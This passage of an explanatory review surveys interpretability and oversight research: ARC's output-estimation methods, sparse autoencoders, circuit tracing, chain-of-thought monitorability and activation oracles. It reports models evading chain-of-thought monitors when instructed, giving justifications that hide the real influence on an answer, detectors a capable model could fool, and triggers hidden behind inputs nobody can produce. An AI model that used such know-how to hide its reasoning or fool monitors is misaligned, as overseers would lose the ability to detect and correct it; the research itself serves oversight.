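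But knowing how to build a good network for a task doesn't explain how the trained one works. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons in its own design. Small errors in ARC's explanation also became more serious as it moved on to more complicated neurons. ARC therefore can't use its explanation to estimate the network's accuracy as well as it could by running the network on random lists. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 16 million times larger than this network.

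ARC regards this kind of manual analysis as a warm-up for an automatic method. The result is still discouraging, because the network is tiny and language models can easily do the task.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's researchers have had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They gave each network random weights, then estimated its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

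A formula can give the exact average output of a single neuron. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

A whole network usually has no practical exact formula, so Wu and colleagues track statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, and second-order cumulants describe how much the values vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates the cumulants after each layer until it reaches the average output.

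The method suits wide networks because each neuron adds up many inputs. Sums of many weakly related quantities tend to follow a bell curve, so the higher-order cumulants are mostly small. With $n$ neurons in each layer and cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of any fixed depth, their best method can reach a sufficiently small target error $n$ times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so the method may do worse on a particular network. The proof also assumes that neurons apply polynomial functions to their inputs, but in most of the experiments they did not.

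In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. They don't show how much running time the method saves, because the current code spends most of its time on steps that add few operations to the count.

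The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. If an event has a small probability $p$, estimating $p$ from $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of about $p/N$. Guessing that the event never happens gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. Wu and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as many operations as it takes to run the network on 5,695 inputs. That many random inputs would almost certainly include no examples of the event.

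### Trained networks

These guarantees apply only before training, because the method treats the weights as independent random numbers, which they no longer are once training has changed them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one with twice as many neurons per layer. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

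For trained networks, they propose dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder. The explaining algorithm would have to record the structure as it forms. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last layer of weights. The problem remains open for networks in which training changes every layer, as in language models.

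Wu and colleagues nevertheless make a conjecture they admit is bold: a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating an average if it has the record of how training chose the weights. This would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without the game results on which chess ratings are entirely based.

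### Choosing what to estimate

Even a perfect estimator would give an average only over a specified distribution of inputs. Conversations with users are harder to specify than random numbers from a bell curve, so ARC suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. The estimate would then apply only to the inputs which that network generates. Even if a catastrophe had a probability of $10^{-18}$ on those inputs, a user who knew how to cause it might be able to do so every time.

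In the training scheme that ARC describes, an algorithm therefore searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe. But some triggers may be impossible to generate. ARC's example is a model that becomes dangerous only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. A developer who can't factor the number can't test the model on that input. ARC accepts that its method would have to allow for inputs that nobody can produce.

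Someone also has to define a catastrophe. ARC imagines a detector made of several AI models that examine each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model could fool them. To address this, ARC proposes explaining why the detector normally reports no catastrophe during training, so that the developer could flag any case in which it reports none for a different reason. This is only an outline so far, and it depends on the same ability to explain trained networks.

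### Trusting an explanation nobody can read

The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true, and ARC argues that it doesn't need to. If researchers could prove that an explaining algorithm leads to accurate estimates, on average over the random choices in training, they wouldn't need to check its explanations individually.

Some true explanations would also take too much computation to check. Suppose that a developer tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, and nothing in its structure explains why. An explaining algorithm that observed the search can report this, but the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but the allowed computing time would then have to be multiplied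 by the size of the network, which is a factor of billions for a language model.

This argument makes most sense for a developer who ran the training and kept a record of it. A regulator who receives only the finished weights has no such record and would have to trust whoever supplied the explanation. The guarantee also holds only on average across contexts, so it allows large errors in a few of them.

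An overseer could check the estimates against samples for events that happen fairly often. If an event is too rare to appear in any sample she could practically collect, she would have to rely on the theory behind the estimates, and no such theory exists yet for networks like the ones she oversees.

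## Sparse dictionaries as descriptions of large language models

ARC gave up on explanations that people can read, in the hope of getting complete ones. Other researchers instead describe language models in terms that people can understand, such as "this pattern appears in text about Texas", and accept that the description leaves a lot out. This has let them work on models as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

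As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list is usually thousands of numbers long, and every layer adds something to these numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that models use more concepts than they have numbers, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many numbers and the patterns overlap.

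### A few directions and an error

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of these patterns and describes each activation with only a few of them. It writes an activation $x$ as

$$x = b + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_nd_n + e$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, called a feature, and is a direction in the space of activations. The number $z_i$ measures how active that feature is, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. The vector $b$ is a fixed starting point, and $e$ is the error, the part the features don't capture. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and give it a label.

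Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for choosing features, to minimise the average of

$$\|e\|^2 + \lambda\,(|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_n|)$$

The first term is the squared length of the error, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions with larger errors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) controls description length directly by keeping only the $k$ most active features for each token, and training minimises only the error.

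Suppose an activation has just four numbers, (7, 5, 5, 1), the average activation is zero, and the dictionary has one direction for each number. The squared length of the activation is 49 + 25 + 25 + 1 = 100, so the shares are easy to read off:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Variance unexplained |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | (7, 0, 0, 0) | 51 | 51% |
| 2 | (7, 5, 0, 0) | 26 | 26% |
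| 3 | (7, 5, 5, 0) | 1 | 1% |

For a real model, researchers add up the squared errors over many activations and divide by the total squared distance from the average activation.

A larger dictionary can reduce the error without making the descriptions longer. If this dictionary also had an entry pointing along (7, 5, 5, 0), a single feature would leave only 1% unexplained. But a dictionary can have a low error and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. A single feature would then reproduce any activation perfectly without explaining anything about it.

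### When a small error changes the answer

In the example, three features explain 99% of the variance. But suppose the model's later layers produce a refusal whenever the fourth number is above 0.5. Then the original activation leads to a refusal and the reconstruction doesn't. Training penalizes errors of the same length equally, although a large error in one direction may have no effect on later layers, which may amplify a tiny error in another.

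To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features trained on activations from 40 billion tokens at one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

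The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. For example, if a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction has avoided 9.82 of the 10 points of damage, or 98.2%. But setting the activation to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and a loss of 2 could take many times more training compute to reach than a loss of 2.18. The comparison with training compute is therefore more informative, though it is still an average over ordinary text and doesn't show which abilities the model lost.

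The dictionary is also far too long for an overseer to read. If each of its 16 million features had a ten-word label, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than a year without a break. Larger models will probably need even longer dictionaries, because Gao and colleagues found that among models of GPT-4's design, larger ones needed more features to reach the same error.

### What the features miss

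In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to predict the error from the original activation using linear formulas, which are weighted sums of the activation's numbers. These formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector.

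The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. The rest stayed about the same size in the middle layers when the number of active features per token was fixed, though it shrank a little in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, larger dictionaries will never remove all of the error.

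Rare concepts are one thing that dictionaries miss. A feature for a rare concept hardly reduces the average error, so training favours features for common ones. Engels and colleagues cite work at Anthropic which found that how often a city, animal or chemical element came up predicted whether a dictionary had a feature for it. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the training data for the GPT-4 dictionary.

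Sparse descriptions also suit concepts that are absent most of the time. If an activation contains many small variations on every token, a few features can't capture them. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell towards a minimum above zero as dictionaries grew, and suggested that unstructured noise might be the reason. Such noise would have no short description, like the patternless errors that spoiled the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

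Other concepts may not correspond to single directions. For instance, a model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which would make it easy to count forward from Saturday to Monday. A dictionary with one feature for each day would reproduce the seven points but not show that they lie on a circle.

To test whether the unpredictable part of the error contains fewer ordinary features, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to label. These differences fit the idea but are small. Leaving out the unpredictable part also makes the model's predictions worse, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved them by about as much as the size of that part would suggest.

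An overseer with access to the activations can calculate the error exactly by subtracting the reconstruction from them. She then knows how much the description missed on each token, but not what it missed.

### Tracing an answer through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model got there. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore imitated the computation as well. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and MLPs process the information at each token. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for all the MLPs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP there and at every later layer. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

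$$\hat{y}_\ell = W_{1\to\ell}\,a_1 + W_{2\to\ell}\,a_2 + \dots + W_{\ell\to\ell}\,a_\ell$$

where $a_j$ lists how active the features at layer $j$ are and $W_{j\to\ell}$ contains their contributions to layer $\ell$. Swapping every MLP for its imitation gives the replacement model. It uses the same kind of attention as the original.

This description can be much larger than the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the number of parameters in a full cross-layer transcoder:

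$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of an activation, and $e$ is the number of features per layer divided by $d$. A language model with 8 billion parameters might have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. With $e = 32$, its transcoder would have about 300 billion parameters, nearly forty times as many as the model. However, the list of features active on a single token can be short.

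Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder with 10 million features, the largest they had trained for a small 18-layer model. The replacement model built with it had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only cases that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. They also trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

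Errors in early layers also affect the later ones, so the replacement model can drift away from the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their original values and add the exact error back at every layer. The corrected model always gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

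They then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph also includes the errors, but no arrows lead into them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts usually cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, and the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

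Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To check this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state, although the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

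The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own rough judgement. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the failures have clear causes. One prompt asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method does not explain. In another case, the model refused a garbled request for software to steal passwords. The graph at the garbled words was almost entirely error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since people who want to misuse a model often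 write strange prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the version with fixed attention, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew substantially over later layers.

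### Measurements from 2026

Newer tools have made the method easier to use, but there is little sign that it has become more faithful. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes open-source software for training cross-layer transcoders, tested on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, both very small by current standards. The transcoders left about 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. Their graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, so roughly 80% of the influence on an answer could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from the transcoders' errors. These scores are similar to those of companies' earlier, unreleased transcoders.

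Researchers have also tried the method on image models, where the loss is easier to see. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The new pictures kept the overall composition and style but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image-recognition model performed nearly as well as before when only its later layers were replaced, but worse when all its layers were replaced for every part of the image.

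Barez and colleagues report that improving a dictionary's error and sparsity does not reliably lead to better results on the tasks people want features for. They also say it is still unclear how faithful cross-layer transcoders are for large models.

### Several explanations that fit

Even a dictionary with no error might not be the only one that fits. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It can describe the activation (3, 3) as three times the third direction, or as three times each of the other two. The model doesn't necessarily use the third direction as a single concept, even though the shorter description may look better.

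This ambiguity shows up in practice when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. An overseer who finds a worrying rare feature should therefore check whether it appears in other dictionaries.

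The same problem affects explanations of whole computations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

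Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms that a neural network might use to compute XOR. For each step of an algorithm, they looked for neurons that might carry it out. They then gave those neurons the values they would have had on a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. The researchers also found many smaller parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and several valid interpretations of each part.

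So passing a demanding test doesn't show that an explanation is the right one, even for a network with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If an overseer only needs to predict the network's output, she can use either algorithm, because both give the same output for each of the four possible inputs. But if she wants to remove an unwanted step, she needs to know which neurons carry it out, and these may differ between the two explanations.

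Evidence beyond a network's answers can sometimes narrow down which method it uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' activations using a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the activations distinguished sorting from counting although the answers did not.

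Sun and Toneva's test doesn't require anyone to know what the algorithms are. They hope researchers can use it to show that a large model solves a task the same way as a small one, and then study only the small one. Their results on language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters are promising, but they come from the simple task of completing a sentence with the right person's name.

### Finding a feature and failing to find one

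A partial dictionary can still be valuable. The Dallas experiment didn't require a feature for every other city or an explanation of the rest of the model. The researchers found a possible mechanism in the graph and tested it by changing the original model. If an overseer found a feature that was active whenever a model inserted a security flaw into its code, and suppressing the feature stopped the flaws, she would have good reason to delay the model's release, even if she didn't know what the other 30 million features did.

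Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets, and in about half of the poems they found features for a possible final word that were active before the line began. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have done so using something the dictionary had missed. The researchers couldn't tell which from the graphs.

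A feature can also be inactive when it should be active. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might be inactive during one kind of deception. Inactive features are also missing from attribution graphs by default. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why the model made up an answer, one needs to know why those features were inactive.

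Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a mechanism for hiding its aims, and that a search of the dictionary would find the mechanism half the time if it exists. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. A search that worked 99% of the time would bring it down to about 0.1%. But nobody knows how often a search would work for such mechanisms, and the rarer a mechanism is in the data used to train the dictionary, the less likely the dictionary is to have a feature for it.

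Barez and colleagues recommend considering a more direct method, such as a linear probe, when the overseer knows what she is looking for. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples of a concept, so it doesn't depend on the dictionary having the right entry. However, it needs those examples, which are easy to collect for Texas but not for a password the overseer doesn't know.

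## Reasoning traces and other descriptions in words

A linear probe tests for one thing that somebody chose in advance, and a dictionary feature needs a label before an overseer can use it. A description in words needs no label, and it may include something she hadn't thought to look for. An AI system can produce such a description by writing out its reasoning as it works, which researchers call its chain of thought. A second model can also take the system's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

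A reasoning trace or other description in words is a highly compressed account of a model's computation. A model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, produces about two million bits of activations for every token. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token it writes carries at most 17 bits. Most of the two million bits are redundant, since anyone with the weights and the preceding text could recompute them. But a person can't make sense of the activations, so what she learns depends on which parts of the computation end up in the text.

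### When a task forces reasoning into the text

A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers. A layer can use results from earlier layers, at that token and the tokens before it, but not from later layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each step needs the previous result, the model can't finish it in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back at least nine times.

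A model can do a short calculation in its layers without writing out the steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It wrote only the answer, 49, so an overseer reading the output would not have seen the intermediate steps. The researchers found traces of 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

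GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that when Astra has to answer immediately, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using only maths problems.

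These figures are rough. Astra did so well that the researchers' usual formula gave 2.5 hours. They got 19 minutes only by adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. The time a person takes is also a poor guide to how many steps a model needs, since a person may spend ten minutes looking up something the model has memorised. Astra got only 31% of the sudoku puzzles right.

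Extra text can help a model without describing anything. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition maths questions raised Astra's accuracy from 77% to about 89%. The extra tokens gave the model more opportunity to compute, but an overseer who read them would learn nothing about the solution.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it may leave out something important. Suppose a model values a house after the owner mentions that he hopes for a high price. The arithmetic takes a page, so the model must write it out. But choosing which recent sales to compare takes only a step or two, and the owner's remark can influence that choice without appearing in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in cases where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. The paper's standard is only that a monitor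 can identify the key factors behind the answer, since a chain of thought can't reflect every detail of a computation.

A design change could let models do more computation before they write anything. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers more than once. In the example with 100 layers, ten loops would be enough for all 1,000 steps. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps.

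### Measuring monitorability

A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can infer particular properties of the model's behaviour from it. Guan and others at OpenAI published a set of tests for this in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how they work. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what a grader has established. There are three types of test:

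- Intervention tests make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question, and ask whether it influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems that have few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something a grader can measure reliably, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

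*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these evaluations. It hides the model's final answer from the monitor, so the monitor has to rely on the reasoning and the task.

The main score, called g-mean², combines two rates. In the simple form that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, it is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.25.

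The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, but its usefulness to an overseer does. If the model cheats in one run in 1,000, then over 100,000 runs the same monitor would catch 80 of the 100 cases of cheating but also flag 9,990 honest runs. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Another difficulty with intervention tests is that nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint. Suppose a model gives a particular answer in 20 out of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 out of 100 with a hint that suggests it. The hint must have caused at least 50 of those 70 answers. It could have caused all 70 if it also turned the model away from that answer in 20 other runs. A monitor that flags 50 runs may therefore be perfect, or it may have missed 20 answers that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) accounts for this by using both a lower and an upper bound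 in its score. The score doesn't count cases in which a hint influences the reasoning but leaves the outcome unchanged.

Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, as Guan and others found in 2025 and OpenAI found again with Astra. In both studies, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only a model's actions and final outputs. The extra reasoning gives an overseer a better description but takes more computing time to write and read.

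A stronger monitor could correct some errors, but no monitor can find evidence in an empty chain of thought. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor in the Astra tests. In two cases, Sol misread long chains of thought, for example by mixing up whether the user had approved an action before or after the code ran. A stronger monitor might have got these right.

Further training can change monitorability in either direction. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and reported that monitorability improved as a side effect. OpenAI's results for its newest model are much less encouraging.

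### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra's average score was lower at most lengths. The main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, sometimes almost empty, and often leave out the evidence the monitor needs.

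On several tests, the difference nearly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained on two others. One of these concerns how a patient's opinion influences answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning may not help in such cases, because it can add detail to the justification without mentioning the opinion.

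Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this improvement is real, since Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But when monitors could see everything, including the reasoning, Astra still scored lower than Sol at most lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

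OpenAI released the model anyway because other tests suggested that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. These counts include only what the monitor can detect, so they exaggerate the improvement if Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. The better scores from actions alone make this less of a worry.

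OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is investigating alternatives, such as monitoring activations directly.

### Training a model to read activations

If a language model can answer questions about a paragraph, researchers may be able to train it to answer questions about activations too. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, began with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They wrote a question for this copy, the oracle, and put placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder they added an activation from the original model to the oracle's own:

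$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and $v$ is the activation from the model under study. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so that activations of different sizes have a similar effect.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the original model had received, such as whether to adopt a formal tone. Others were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In other examples, the oracle received activations from a few words of a text and had to predict the words before or after them. Any text can supply these examples without human labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

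Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models whose secrets they knew. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, each trained to help the user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers collected activations from conversations in which the word didn't appear, asked the oracle directly for the word, and checked its answer.

The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In a second test, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. But on one of the three tests of this kind, the oracle did worse than the best method that used only the model's text. That method made the model continue a message beginning with words like "The secret is".

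A random guess at an English word would almost never be right, so a score of 21% shows that the oracle can sometimes extract information about the word from the activations. But an overseer who asked once would usually get the wrong word. She could test each answer, for instance by saying the word to the model to see whether the game ends.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give bad advice on a single subject, such as finance. They ran each model on innocuous prompts before and after this training and gave the oracle the difference in activations. The oracle could often identify the subject, and it did about as well as earlier interpretability methods that needed tuning for each task.

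The oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it relied on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make this easier to trace in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their encoder describes the activation at each token with 16 of 32,768 concepts, and their decoder has to answer using only those concepts. Naming the 16 takes about 196 bits, plus a little more for their strengths, while the activation takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The encoder doesn't see the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions.

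Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder received the activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the original model assumed about its users, holding out questions about gender and age as a test. With enough training on web text, the decoder did about as well on the held-out questions as a similar one that received the full activations. On some harder tasks, though, the short list reduced accuracy.

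In a natural-language autoencoder, one model writes a short description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. A small reconstruction error would show that the text preserves a lot of information, but not that the words mean what a human reader thinks they mean, since the two models could develop a private code.

### Turning computing power into understanding

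Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the concept decoders, argues that assistants like these can turn computing power into understanding. It is hard to work out why a model behaves as it does, but much easier to test a proposed explanation by using it to predict what the model will do and then running the model. A computer can generate and score huge numbers of these predictions, so developers can train an assistant on them much as they train models to solve maths problems. The assistant only needs to be good at explaining AI systems. It could do the compute-intensive search during training and give the overseer a short answer later.

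The results so far support part of this argument. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data usually improved their oracles. But Huang and colleagues found that training their encoder beyond about 100 million tokens did little more to make its concepts easier to interpret. More computing power therefore helps only if the training task continues to reward a better explanation.

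The assistant's answers also need checking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If a user writes an angry message and the oracle reports that the user is angry, it may only have recovered the message, which the overseer could have read herself and which doesn't tell her how the model will respond. Secret words make a better test because they don't appear in the text.

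An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake. A perfect score is also evidence only about questions like those in the test. An overseer can check whether an assistant correctly predicts a model's next sentence, but she may have no independent way to check its answer about whether the model has a hidden aim.

A short list of concepts makes it possible to check some of the decoder's explanations. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model's stated reason for refusing a harmful request was to protect the user, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active in the list, which suggests that liability played a part. Other concepts were less clear. When the original model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included some whose labels referred to the names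 "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Which activity models can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activity that it could express in words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how small changes in an activation affect the model's final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

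Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's ordinary method for choosing words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The more an activation points in the direction for "spider", the more likely the model is, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally able to say, rather than what it is about to say in one context.

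In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest included a lot of information about grammar and other routine matters.

But word directions can affect a model's answers more than their share of the variance suggests. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 90 similar questions, they split the model's representation of the unspoken concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part for that of another concept changed the answer as expected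 in 61% of cases, although this part contained only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they kept the word directions fixed.

Other activity didn't depend on the word directions. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model continued a text that had lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, although no word for the number of characters was active. Number words became active when the researchers asked for that number.

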